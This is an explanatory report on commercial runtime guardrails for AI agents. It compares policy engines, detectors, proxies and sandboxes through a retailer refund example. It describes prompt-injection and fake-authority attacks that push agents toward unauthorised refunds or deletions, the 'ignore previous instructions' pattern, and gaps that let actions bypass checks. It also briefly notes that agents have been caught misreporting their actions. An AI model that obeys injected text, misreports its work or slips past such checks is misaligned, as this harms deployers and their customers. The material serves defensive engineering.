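# The independent market for runtime guardrails around commercial AI agents

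## What runtime guardrails are and who supplies them

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as sending email, changing a database or paying out a refund. A runtime guardrail is a control outside the model that checks, blocks, alters or holds an agent's inputs, outputs or actions while the agent runs. It can be a written rule that caps a payment, a trained classifier that scores incoming text for signs of an attack, or a sealed environment that blocks the agent's access to most files and websites. Training a model to behave well is separate, and the model's developer does it before deployment.

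Companies that use agents can buy such controls, download them free or switch on the ones their cloud provider offers. Vendors sell overlapping products under the names AI firewall, gateway, agent governance and runtime security. AMTSO (2026), a standards body for security product testing, proposed a broad definition in draft guidelines that covers independent products, features of other products, proxies, libraries inside the agent and controls in the operating system. A product also qualifies if its maker merely claims that it reduces harm from attacks on agents. This breadth makes sense for a body that tests such claims, but it means a product can meet the definition without any evidence that it works.

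### From a customer's message to a refund

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, and a customer reports a broken kettle. The message goes to the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into actions and feeds back the results. The harness combines the message with the retailer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model as one long text. The model returns text that may include a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as the order-lookup function with the kettle's order number. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A turn or two later, the model returns a call to the refund function with an amount, and the harness passes the call to the payment system, which refunds the customer.

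An AI model does not touch a payment system directly. It only produces text, which other software has to act on. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argues from this that a control can sit at the handover between the two. An agent's run has more than one handover, and Microsoft lists eight points in its Agent Control Specification, an open format for stating where in the run a check should happen and what should follow from it. A proxy, which controls traffic between an agent and its tools or the internet, can reach only some of these points. agentgateway (2026), an open-source proxy project, lists four of the eight as within its reach and leaves the others to code inside the application.

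| Point in the run | What a control could check in the refund case | Within agentgateway's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Which agent this is, for whom it runs, which tools it has loaded | No |
| Customer's input | Signs of an attack in the message | No |
| Before the model call | The whole text about to go to the model, tool descriptions included | Yes |
| After the model call | The model's answer, before the harness acts on it | Yes |
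| Before the tool call | The name of the tool, the user and the amount | Yes |
| After the tool call | The order record or receipt, before it goes back to the model | Yes |
| Final output | Another customer's details in the reply | No |
| Shutdown | Session totals and the log | No |

The check before the tool call matters most here, because the refund is still only a request and the control can check the exact amount. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule in Cedar, Amazon's open-source permissions language, that lets the refund tool run only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The user's name comes from a login token, which the model cannot write, while the amount comes from the model. A customer might slip in a prompt injection, which is text hidden in material the agent reads and meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. If the model then requests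 a $5,000 refund, the call fails regardless of what led the model to request it.

The same rule allows a $499 refund to a customer who is owed nothing, and allows it again a minute later. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can also write rules that take earlier actions into account. These can require an earlier approval, stop an action after a set number of uses or keep a running total under a budget. They cover only one session, so a fraudster who opens a new chat would presumably start with a new budget unless the retailer keeps count somewhere else. Other products can involve a person. *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* (Riley, 2026) describes a start-up's control that lets the application halt a refund, ask an employee to approve it or send the agent an explanation. A second check then verifies the result before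 the workflow continues.

All of this assumes that the refund passes through the checkpoint. An agent with only a lookup tool and a refund tool has few other ways to act, but one that can also run code or open its own network connections has many. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and measures which ones a control checks, verifying the results with a sensor in the operating system's kernel. By the paper's analysis, a plain gateway checks one of the 15. The paper also tests a harness's own permission system combined with a gateway from Microsoft's free toolkit. Together they checked every tool call, but eight other actions (file writes, new processes, direct network connections, access to credentials) went ahead in every run without a policy check.

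Moving the control into the kernel lets it observe more paths, in principle 13 of the 15. But a kernel control works with file names and network addresses, so it could not distinguish a refund of $5 from one of $5,000. The one kernel product tested also missed all seven tool calls. The test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so much of the map is based on analysis rather than testing. An action counted as "checked" if a control examined it, whether or not the control reached the right answer.

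### The four parties

Four kinds of company are involved in the refund. The lab trained the model. The tool vendor makes a product the agent runs in or acts on, which here is the payment service, the help-desk software or the cloud host. The deployer, here the retailer, puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The guardrail vendor, which may be a company or a project, supplies the outside control.

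The lab, the payment service, the retailer and the guardrail vendor can each do different things to prevent a bad refund. The lab can make its model less likely to follow hidden instructions, for every customer at once, but it doesn't know this retailer's refund limit. The payment service can refuse a second refund on the same order no matter who asks. The retailer knows the limit and can also choose not to give the agent a refund tool. The guardrail vendor supplies software to enforce a limit, but the retailer usually still has to write the rule. Amazon's software will catch a rule that contradicts itself, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at the same time, but it can't detect that a manager typed $500 instead of $50.

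One company can also fill several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, rents out cloud computing and sells a guardrail service on its cloud. A retailer that buys all three from Google has a simpler contract, but if the refund goes wrong, it is harder to tell whether Google failed as the model developer, the cloud provider or the guardrail vendor.

### Why buyers want a check outside the model

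The simplest way to limit an agent's refunds is to write "never refund more than $500" into its standing instructions. Microsoft calls such instructions useful but unenforceable, since they reach the model in the same stream as the customer's message, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. AWS tells customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. According to *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026), NVIDIA uses the term "agent drift" for an agent that moves away from its instructions, which can happen without an attacker because of an ambiguous prompt, a bug, a missing tool or a very long task. NVIDIA's platform, launched in September, spreads enforcement across software and hardware (NVIDIA, 2026).

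All three companies supply outside controls, so their agreement that customers need them is weak evidence by itself. They are right, however, that a language model has no reliably separate channel for instructions and that text it reads can imitate them.

A retailer could enforce a firm limit in other ways. It could code the cap into the refund tool, which might work as well as any product on sale if it has only one agent and one refund tool. AWS concedes that such checks are more robust than prompts, but says they become hard to audit and manage when they are scattered across many tools and services. The retailer could instead script the whole conversation, but it would lose most of the benefit of using a model. It could also have an employee approve every refund, but employees who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The case for buying an outside control therefore gets stronger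 as the number of agents and tools grows, and it may be weak for a small shop with one chatbot.

A large company is unlikely to stay with one lab's models or one way of building agents. The common agent frameworks, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, have hooks for guardrails, but Microsoft complains that a security team has to rewrite the same policy for each framework. Under Microsoft's own specification, agents written in different programming languages can load the same policy file and get the same verdict. Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* advertises similar freedom at the network level, where a company can switch model providers behind the proxy. The refund limit is the retailer's own business rule and shouldn't have to change when the model does.

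Guardrails can also serve auditors by logging what an agent did. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells agent security. The figure therefore needs some discounting, but the number of products that advertise a log suggests that the demand is real. Amazon's policy service records every enforcement decision, and Arcjet keeps the actions, inputs and policy evaluations of each run together. An outside log is useful because the agent did not write it, and Abinaya notes that labs, in their own evaluations, have caught agents inaccurately reporting what they had done.

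Such a log can also be incomplete. In tests by Toyoda and colleagues, actions that did not pass through a checkpoint left no decision record. An auditor who reads only the gateway's log could therefore miss an agent copying the customer database out by another route.

### The suppliers

The products fall roughly into five kinds. A policy engine applies written rules to decide whether to allow an action, and gives the same answer to the same inputs. A detector is a trained model that estimates how likely a text or action is to be an attack or a breach of policy. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, gives a score of 0.001 to a harmless sample and 1.000 to one that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Someone has to choose the score at which to block. Prompt Guard reads 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so longer texts must be split first. Microsoft runs detectors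 at four points in Foundry, its platform for building agents.

Vendors also sell proxies under the names "gateway" and "agent firewall". A sandbox restricts what the agent can reach, without having to detect what the agent is trying to do. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits the files an agent can open, the addresses it can contact and the system functions it can use, and gives it placeholders instead of real passwords. Monitoring platforms find the agents running in a company, watch what they do and enforce policy. These platforms often include several of the other kinds of guardrail.

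The examples below come from suppliers' documentation, Toyoda and colleagues, and the Agent Security Index, an online directory. The directory covers the monitoring platforms and OpenShell in two of its pages, *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* and *Agent runtime security & posture*.

| Kind | Product (owner or host) | Licence or price | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | MIT, free | Applies written rules at eight points in the run | Microsoft |
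| Policy engine | Policy in Bedrock AgentCore (Amazon) | Cloud service; the Cedar language is open source | Checks each tool call that passes through Amazon's gateway | AWS |
| Detector | NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Open source | Runs programmable checks on topic, safety and attacks | Agent Security Index |
| Detector | LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Open source | Combines an attack detector, a check against the agent's goal and a code scanner | Toyoda and colleagues |
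| Detector | Lakera Guard, now Check Point AI Guardrails (Check Point) | Commercial | Screens prompts, outputs and tool calls | Agent Security Index |
| Detector | Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | Cloud service | Filters content, personal data and attacks | Agent Security Index |
| Detector | Model Armor (Google) | Cloud service | Screens prompts, responses and agent interactions | Agent Security Index |
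| Detector | Foundry guardrails (Microsoft) | Cloud service; agent version in preview | Scans input, tool calls, tool responses and output | Microsoft |
| Proxy | agentgateway (Agentic AI Foundation) | Apache 2.0 | Routes and filters traffic to models and tools | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Proxy | FortiAIGate (Fortinet) | Commercial | Blocks attacks and data leaks in prompts, outputs and tool calls | Agent Security Index |
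| Sandbox | OpenShell (NVIDIA) | Apache 2.0 | Isolates each agent and limits files, network and credentials | Agent Security Index |
| Monitoring platform | Zenity (no larger owner on record) | Commercial, no public price | Checks agent actions in real time | Agent Security Index |
| Monitoring platform | Noma Security (no larger owner on record) | Commercial, no public price | Governs agents and detects attacks as they run | Agent Security Index |
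| Monitoring platform | AI Defense (Cisco) | Commercial; its Quarry rule engine is Apache 2.0 | Finds AI systems, attack-tests models, enforces guardrails from the network | Agent Security Index |
| Monitoring platform | Falcon Guardian (CrowdStrike) | Commercial | Finds agents on devices and in the cloud, and stops rogue ones | Agent Security Index |

The kinds of guardrails overlap. Amazon's policy engine can use a detector's score as one input to a written rule, and Noma's runtime product plugs into OpenShell, where it inspects prompts and tool calls.

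A control in a cloud provider's catalogue may also do less than a customer assumes. Foundry's guardrails apply only to agents that customers develop in Foundry's own agent service. An agent's guardrail fully replaces the one on its model, so a customer who writes a custom guardrail without tool-call controls gets no scanning of tool calls. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a review of AI agents on the market by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that across the industry the controls that would contain an agent are commonly switched off by default, optional or behind a paywall. It also found that 83% of claimed defences have no public evidence to support them. Adversa has an interest in reporting weak defences, but the Foundry documentation is at least consistent with its claim about how controls ship.

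The Agent Security Index can be used, with some care, to count suppliers. On 20 November 2026 it listed 102 tools, marking 42 as open source and 28 as acquired or parent-owned. Its compilers check each listing against the vendor's own site, record the date of the check and publish the data. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) adds that acquisition records link to a source, and that a blank price means the compilers could not verify a public one. However, many entries still lack test results and are marked "Lab: pending", and the index describes its platform comparison as based on facts, not test scores.

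The figure of 102 is too high for runtime guardrails alone, because it includes 45 tools for attack-testing agents, managing their identities or tracing what they did. The other 57 are closer to runtime guardrails: 17 prompt-injection firewalls, 23 runtime platforms, and 17 gateways and scanners for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents find and call tools hosted by other software. The index grew from 78 tools in mid-October to 102 in late November, but not all of the additions were new products. For instance, it added OpenShell on 22 October, but NVIDIA's *What is the best open-source runtime for running customer AI agents* was already promoting it in March.

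In the October data, 11 of the 14 MCP gateways and scanners were open source or had an open-source edition, compared with one of the 12 runtime platforms. Of the 62 tools that were not purely open source, 38 had no public price. Ultra Security and Knostic, which do publish prices, both bill the deployer. Ultra Security charges $1 per 1,000 agent actions after a free monthly allowance, and Knostic charges teams $15 per user per month.

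Forecasts of the market's size deserve suspicion for much the same reasons. Market-research firms issue them, largely to sell the full reports, and vendors quote them to customers and investors. A forecaster has to multiply buyers by prices, but most prices are secret, many products are free, and the bigger sellers include guardrails in suites that customers may buy for other reasons. Forecasts also depend on which products are counted, since including tools for identity, attack-testing and tracing raises the number in the index from 57 to 102.

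### Senses of "independent"

A guardrail can be independent of the model, the lab, the cloud or any larger owner, but few products are independent of all four.

Independence from the model is the easiest kind to achieve, and everything in the table has it in some form. NVIDIA goes further with OpenShell, placing its policies at the system level, out of the agent's reach. By contrast, Toyoda and colleagues class NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall as controls that run inside the harness's process. Those two are separate from the model but still run within the agent's software, which could matter a good deal if the agent can run code in that process.

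Labs also supply guardrails. Meta publishes LlamaFirewall and trains the Muse Spark models, Google offers both Model Armor and Gemini, and OpenAI now sells its own checks. A lab may well know its model's weak spots better than any outsider, but it also has a commercial reason to dislike a product whose alarms make the model look bad.

Cloud providers' guardrails vary in how closely they are tied to the provider's own platform. Amazon's policy service governs only the traffic that a customer routes through Amazon's gateway, and Foundry's guardrails apply only within Foundry's agent service. Model Armor works with any model through an API, and Bedrock Guardrails can check models outside Bedrock. A retailer could change models and keep either of these two, but it would still be a customer of that cloud.

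Fewer tools are still independent of a larger owner. The index labels 28 as acquired or parent-owned, but this understates the trend because the label generally leaves out products that big companies built themselves. Of the 17 listings under prompt-injection firewalls, six carry the label and another eight come from NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Cloudflare, Akamai and Fortinet. The other three are NeuralTrust, Lasso Security and Vigil, and Vigil's developers last pushed code in January 2024. Start-ups have stayed independent more often among the monitoring platforms, although Google bought one of the best known, Wiz, in March 2026. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists the rising start-ups Noma and JetStream alongside Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

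Agentgateway, by contrast, is hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. According to the foundation, the project's creators started it in March 2025, gave it to the Linux Foundation that August because they wanted vendor-neutral governance, and later moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation. Contributors come from more than 60 organisations, including Microsoft and Salesforce, so no single company can easily steer the project to favour its own cloud. But a retailer using the free version has no vendor to call when a bad refund gets through, unless it pays for support.

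## A policy engine that Microsoft gives away

The retailer from the kettle example could write its own code to enforce a refund limit, or it could download a free policy engine from Microsoft. Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell the code. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) lists seven packages, including ones for agent identity, emergency shutdown and reliability. A refund limit needs only the rule checks and the log, which are also all that most teams use, according to the project's home page, Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*.

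### How the toolkit checks a call

A developer at the retailer first has to apply the rules to the refund tool. Microsoft's *2-Line Governance with govern()* shows how to do this in two lines of code. One imports the `govern` function, and the other passes it the refund tool and a file of rules. The harness then gets the resulting wrapper in place of the original tool. When the model requests a refund, the harness calls the wrapper, which checks the rules and contacts the payment system only if they permit the call. Otherwise, it raises an error or runs a function the developer has supplied for that case, such as one that tells the agent the reason.

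The rules can use only the facts that the connecting code passes to them. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), the engine's draft specification, requires the tool's name and its arguments, which for a refund would include the order number and the amount. The agent's ID, an ID for the call and other metadata are optional. The engine doesn't look up the order or the customer's history on its own.

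Each rule has a priority number and tests one fact against one value, for example whether an amount is greater than 100. The engine checks the rules from the highest priority down, and the first one that matches decides the outcome. If none matches, the engine applies the file's default. A rule can allow the call, deny it, or allow it and mark it for later review.

The specification has no outcome for requesting human approval, so Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* adds one by convention. The rule denies the call with a message that includes the words "requires human approval". When the retailer's code finds that phrase, it queues the request for staff. Microsoft acknowledges that this is fragile. If someone rewords the message, every refund that should be held for approval is refused outright, and nobody may notice until a real one fails. The `govern` wrapper avoids the problem with a separate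 "require approval" outcome.

### Three calls through one rule set

Suppose the retailer lets the agent look up orders and issue refunds up to $100, requires a person to approve larger refunds, and never lets the agent delete a record. Because a rule in the specification's format tests only one fact, the retailer needs several rules, arranged carefully.

| Priority | Rule | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
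| 100 | No deletions | Tool is `delete_record` | Deny |
| 90 | Lookups | Tool is `lookup_order` | Allow |
| 80 | No other tools | Tool is not `issue_refund` | Deny |
| 70 | Small refunds | Amount is 100 or less | Allow |
| 60 | Large refunds | Amount is more than 100 | Deny, "requires human approval" |
| – | Default | No rule matches | Deny |

The model first requests a $40 refund for the kettle. None of the three rules about tools applies to the refund tool, so the engine skips them. It then matches "Small refunds" and stops there, and the refund goes through.

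The next request is for a $250 refund on a coffee machine. This time "Large refunds" matches. The retailer's code finds the phrase in the message and creates a ticket with the agent's ID, the action and the reason. The agent then waits, and the refund goes ahead only if a manager approves it within 300 seconds. A manager who is away could miss that limit, but the retailer can change it.

Finally, a prompt injection in a customer's message leads the model to try to delete an order record. The "No deletions" rule matches at once, and the engine denies the call. Staff never see the request, so they don't spend time on something the retailer would always refuse.

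The rule set is unsafe without "No other tools", which is easy to leave out. "Small refunds" checks only the amount, so it would also allow a $90 gift card if the agent had a tool for issuing one. The order of the rules matters too, but not every part of the toolkit follows it. By default, `govern` lets any matching denial override the other rules, whatever its priority, and Microsoft uses the same setting in its sample code for .NET, its programming platform. Under that setting, the rules in the table would block every order lookup, because a lookup matches both "Lookups" and "No other tools".

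Each time the engine decides on an action, it logs the policy's name, the rule that matched, the decision, the time and a copy of the facts it used. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* cautions that the log records attempted actions, not their results, so for the kettle it would show that the engine allowed a $40 refund but not whether the customer got the money. The engine also logs approvals with the approver's identity, which is whatever the retailer's code supplies. The demonstration code in Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* automatically approves a $5,000 transfer and enters the treasury team's email address as the approver.

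### When the check itself fails

If the engine crashes or can't read a rule, the specification requires it to deny the call and log the error. The approval step also ends in a denial if the approval system is missing, broken or unresponsive. This is sensible for refunds, because money refunded by mistake may be impossible to recover, whereas a delay annoys the customer.

Trouble is more likely in situations that the engine doesn't treat as errors. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, the engine allows everything, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". If a fact is missing, the engine treats any condition that depends on it as false. For example, if the refund tool gave the amount under another name, such as `total`, neither refund rule in the table would match, and the example's default would deny the call. But Microsoft's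 standard default is to allow, so a retailer that had kept it would pay refunds of any size. According to Microsoft's *Policy Engine*, the ready-made connector for Microsoft's own agent framework gives the rules the agent, the message, the time and a message count, but no refund amount. A cap on the amount would therefore never match, and no error would appear.

The specification is also inconsistent about rules stored on an outside server. One passage requires a denial if the server can't be reached. Another requires the engine to skip any server that returns an error and to apply the default if they all do. With a default of "allow", an outage could switch off the refund limit. Connectors also differ. The one in Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, written for another agent framework, denies unmatched calls but lets the developer choose to proceed when the check fails. Microsoft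 recommends a strict mode for production, which denies anything without explicit permission, and a retailer would be unwise to run refunds without it.

### Rego, Cedar and Amazon's engine

Many companies have already written rules about who may reach which server or database, and the toolkit can reuse them. Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* covers two languages. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a free general-purpose policy engine. A typical Rego file denies every call by default, then lists conditions, any one of which is enough to permit a call. Cedar, Amazon's language, has `permit` and `forbid` statements about who is acting, the action and its target. The toolkit translates each call into these terms, so `issue_refund` becomes the Cedar action "IssueRefund".

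If the retailer mixes languages, the toolkit tries rules in its own format first and turns to Rego or Cedar only if none matches, so a broad "allow" in that format overrides a Cedar statement forbidding the same call. If the retailer hasn't installed the full Rego engine, the toolkit falls back on a simplified one whose listed features include "equal" and "not equal" but not "greater than", which a refund cap needs. Running the full engine as a command-line program solves this but adds roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds to each call.

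Amazon built its policy service on Cedar alone and, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), released it fully on 3 March, a month before Microsoft's launch. A single Cedar statement, like the earlier one for John, can test the tool, the user and the amount together. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that Cedar refuses anything that no statement permits, and that a `forbid` overrides any `permit` regardless of order, so there are no priorities to set incorrectly. Amazon's customers can also write a rule in ordinary language and have software convert it to Cedar, though someone still has to check the result.

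Amazon runs the check at its gateway, outside the agent's code, while Microsoft's wrapper normally runs inside that code. According to the specification, a compromised agent in the same process could alter the facts that the engine receives, so sensitive uses should have a separate process or cryptographically signed facts. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so an Amazon customer who wants a manager to review a $250 refund has to build the approval step. Microsoft supplies a queue, a timeout and an option to require several approvers. Its toolkit also runs on any cloud, or on a machine with no internet connection. Cedar's simpler logic is probably the safer choice for a retailer that already sends its traffic through Amazon's gateway, while the toolkit is more useful to one with agents on several clouds.

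### Telling the model or removing the tool

Microsoft and Amazon sell or promote these engines on the claim that instructions to the model are not enough. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this claim with 507 tools in MCP format, modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub and labelled by area, such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks, each tempting an agent to use a tool from an off-limits area. A quarter name the forbidden operation, a quarter only imply it, a quarter claim special authority, and a quarter lead up to it with a harmless request. In one task, an analytics agent gets a message from a supposed chief financial officer demanding an urgent $5,000 refund.

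Three models each did the tasks under three conditions. With no guidance, the model received between 71 and 182 tools, both permitted and forbidden. With instructions, it received the same tools, plus a list of the permitted ones and an order to use no others. With the proxy, it received only the permitted tools, and the proxy also checked each call in case the model named a tool it had not been shown.

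| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | With instructions | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of special authority worked especially well on Haiku. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks with no guidance, and in 22% even with instructions. Qwen did worst on requests that only implied the forbidden action, choosing a forbidden tool in 58% of them despite its instructions.

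The zeros are true by construction, as Uppala says, because a model can't use a tool that the proxy withholds. The main finding is the rates under instructions, which probably overstate the danger because Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task, leaving them no way to decline. A second test let the models make no call and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With instructions alone, Haiku made no call on 99% of those requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Uppala also tried only one wording of the instructions, and none of the three models is close to the best available in late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the spread between them suggests that a retailer can't assume a new model will follow a list as well as the old one did.

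Microsoft got a similar result in an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile. When the rules were only in the instructions, the violation rate was 26.67%. With the toolkit, it was 0% on the same scenarios, according to *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* by PolicyLayer, which sells a rival engine. The 0% rate presumably depends on someone having written rules that fit the scenarios.

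The proxy added little delay. On a single machine, its median processing time was 1.5 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took under 4.5 milliseconds, while a model typically takes half a second to 30 seconds to answer. Microsoft says its own rule check takes under 0.1 milliseconds, rising to 5 to 50 milliseconds for messages between agents that have to verify each other over a network.

Removing tools had a mixed effect on legitimate work. Llama completed 82% of legitimate requests with the proxy, up from 78% with instructions, but Qwen's completion rate fell from 61% to 49%. The proxy refused no permitted calls, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could see.

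### What written rules miss

A proxy like Uppala's would stop an analytics agent from paying refunds, but it can't block refunds by the retailer's customer-service agent, which needs the refund tool to do its job. A permitted call can also be the wrong one. In Uppala's second test, even with the forbidden tools gone, Llama made a call in 71% of the cases where no permitted tool could do what the user wanted.

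The rule set for refunds has the same weakness as the $500 cap in Cedar. It would allow three undeserved refunds of $95 but send a single refund of $285 to a manager. The engine keeps no running total of money unless the retailer's code supplies one, and its nearest built-in substitute is a cap on tool calls, set at ten per request by default. PolicyLayer's rules can keep a running total, and the company gives an example that limits a single charge to $500 and a day's charges to $10,000. But it concedes that such rules can't catch new attacks that nobody wrote a rule for.

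Permitted calls can also combine to cause harm. In Microsoft's example, an agent allowed to read the customer database and post to Slack, the workplace chat service, could copy the customer list into a public channel without breaking a rule. Microsoft points out that ordinary access control can't handle this, because the same Slack login is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

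*Agent Control Specification* describes Microsoft's answer, a policy layer of the same name for version 5.0 of the toolkit. The retailer's software labels data by sensitivity as the agent reads it, so a rule can stop an agent that has read something confidential from posting to an open channel. Rules can also alter content, for instance by blacking out a card number, and escalating to a person is now a formal outcome. However, the new engine keeps no memory between checks, so the retailer's software has to track the labels and supply the relevant history every time.

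### Who has to get the rules right

Microsoft is open about leaving this work to the deployer. Microsoft employee mosiddi (2026) writes in the post *Agent Governance Toolkit* that the toolkit's sample rules "must be reviewed and customized" before use and that no built-in set is exhaustive.

The samples show why. One file, named "strict" and intended for production, has a default of "deny". But its lowest-priority rule marks for later review every call that names a tool, and marked calls go ahead. Since the first matching rule decides, the default never applies to them. The file blocks code execution, shell commands and calls that exceed a few limits, but lets everything else through, including a $5,000 refund. In Microsoft's Rego tutorial, a comment describes one rule as blocking file deletion "unconditionally". The rule actually lets everyone use every other tool, and a separate rule still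 lets administrators delete files. These are only teaching examples, but whoever wrote them presumably knows the toolkit better than most retailers will.

The toolkit lets a company's head office put its rules in a top-level folder and other teams add theirs below. A team can't replace a head-office ban with a rule of the same name, but it can mark its own file as not inheriting from above, which drops all the head-office rules. So the company also has to control who may edit the files.

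Under the licence, the retailer bears the loss if a rule turns out to be wrong. The standard MIT text provides software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for claims and damages, though a court might not uphold that exclusion in full. Some of this burden is fair, because only the retailer knows what its refund limit should be. Microsoft is better placed to fix an unsafe default or a misleading sample, since one correction would reach every user. But the licence does not require Microsoft to make corrections or pay for losses, so its main reasons to fix such errors are to protect its reputation and help sell its other products.

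### Why Microsoft gives it away

Microsoft says it gives the toolkit away because the governance of agents is too important for one vendor to control, and at launch it said it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation. The design supports this to some extent, since the core packages need no Microsoft service and the rules and logs use standard formats that customers can take elsewhere.

But a free engine that works everywhere can still make Microsoft money if enough of its users end up on Azure, the company's cloud. The launch post recommends Azure as the fastest route to production. In May, Microsoft (2026) presented the toolkit as the companion to its agent framework, with managed hosting on its Foundry service. A company that trusts its agents will probably run more of them, which takes models and computing power that Microsoft sells.

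Microsoft would also benefit if its rule format became the common one. Its page on the Agent Control Specification includes endorsements from IBM, KPMG and several security vendors. Obsidian Security says it enforces such rules inside third-party applications, and Aviatrix says it enforces them on the network, which the agent doesn't control. These vendors have good reason to support a free standard, because it makes the rules portable and they can still sell the enforcement.

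The effect on other paid rivals depends on what they sell. Vendors can't easily charge much for checking a refund against a limit when Microsoft does it for free. They can still charge for running totals, a hosted service, help with writing rules, or support when something breaks. The October directory data fit this, since most MCP gateways and scanners had a free edition while almost none of the broader runtime platforms did. A start-up that sells little more than a rule engine is in a weaker position, especially if buyers assume that the free download comes with ready-to-use rules.

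## Lakera Guard and the buying-up of guardrail start-ups

Lakera Guard is one of the best-known commercial detectors, which try to spot instructions aimed at the agent in text such as a customer's message about a kettle. A written rule can stop a refund above $100, but it can't recognize such instructions. David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021. The company had offices in Zurich and San Francisco and raised about $31 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025). Check Point, a security company known mainly for firewalls, agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025. It now calls the product AI Guardrails, but researchers mostly still use the old name.

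### From a customer's message to a flag

Most detectors of this kind are small language models. The maker labels many texts as either attacks or harmless and trains the model to score them accordingly. The score for a new text then reflects how much it resembles the attacks in the training data, rather than whether it would do harm. The detector can therefore give a low score to a politely worded fraud and a high score to a harmless manual full of commands.

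Lakera collected examples of attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Check Point (2025) counts more than 80 million attack patterns from the game, and SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* says that Lakera uses it to train its defences. The game gave Lakera far more examples than its own staff could have written, though players may not write like a fraudster who wants a refund.

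The retailer's software sends the service a web request before passing the customer's message to the model. According to Check Point's *Screen content for threats*, the request can contain the conversation so far, with each message labelled by role (such as system, user or tool), and the definitions of the agent's tools. A project ID identifies which of the retailer's settings to apply. The reply's `flagged` field is either true or false. The retailer can make the same request after an order lookup, to check for instructions hidden in the order notes.

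The service doesn't block anything itself. The retailer's code can drop a flagged message, ask the customer to confirm, or just log it.

The true-or-false answer is based on a confidence level. Check Point's *Guard Results API Endpoint* describes a separate request that returns this level for each detector, from L1 ("confident") to L5 ("unlikely"). The customer decides how confident a detector must be before the service flags a text, and Check Point's *Policies* lists four settings. The most lenient, L1, should produce very few false alarms. The strictest, L4, which Check Point calls "paranoid", should miss very few attacks but raises more false alarms.

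L4 is the default. A request without a project ID gets L4 with all of Check Point's standard checks, including those for personal data, offensive content and unknown links. This is safer than the permissive defaults in Microsoft's toolkit, but Check Point warns that customers need to change the settings to avoid a high rate of false alarms. If a retailer keeps the defaults, its agent may turn away ordinary customers, and the retailer may then stop enforcing the checks altogether.

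Customers can first run the service in "Detect" mode, which records detections but always returns `flagged` as false. Staff can then review the detections and count the false alarms. They can't count missed attacks from these records, because those attacks produce no detections. To count them, the retailer would have to plant some attacks of its own.

The way a customer connects the service also affects the results. Lakera tells evaluators that the most common cause of false alarms is code that puts the company's own instructions into the user's message, where they look like an attack. The service can screen tool calls, as Check Point's *API Overview* explains, but the Lakera plugin for Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, doesn't send it the arguments of those calls. If a retailer used that plugin, Lakera wouldn't check a call for a $5,000 refund. A missed attack could therefore result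 from Check Point's model, the retailer's threshold or the plugin, and the contract may cap what Check Point owes whatever the cause.

### What 98% and 0.5% mean in use

When Check Point announced the purchase, it advertised a detection rate above 98%, a false-positive rate below 0.5% and a response time under 50 milliseconds, but did not specify in the announcement the test or sensitivity level behind these figures. Lakera has also advertised false-positive rates as low as 0.1–0.2%. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper from a rival vendor, traces that claim to Lakera's internal benchmark, with settings tuned for each customer. The rival has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but Lakera's own guide also describes a rate of about 0.1% as the result of a successful evaluation, after its experts have helped choose the settings.

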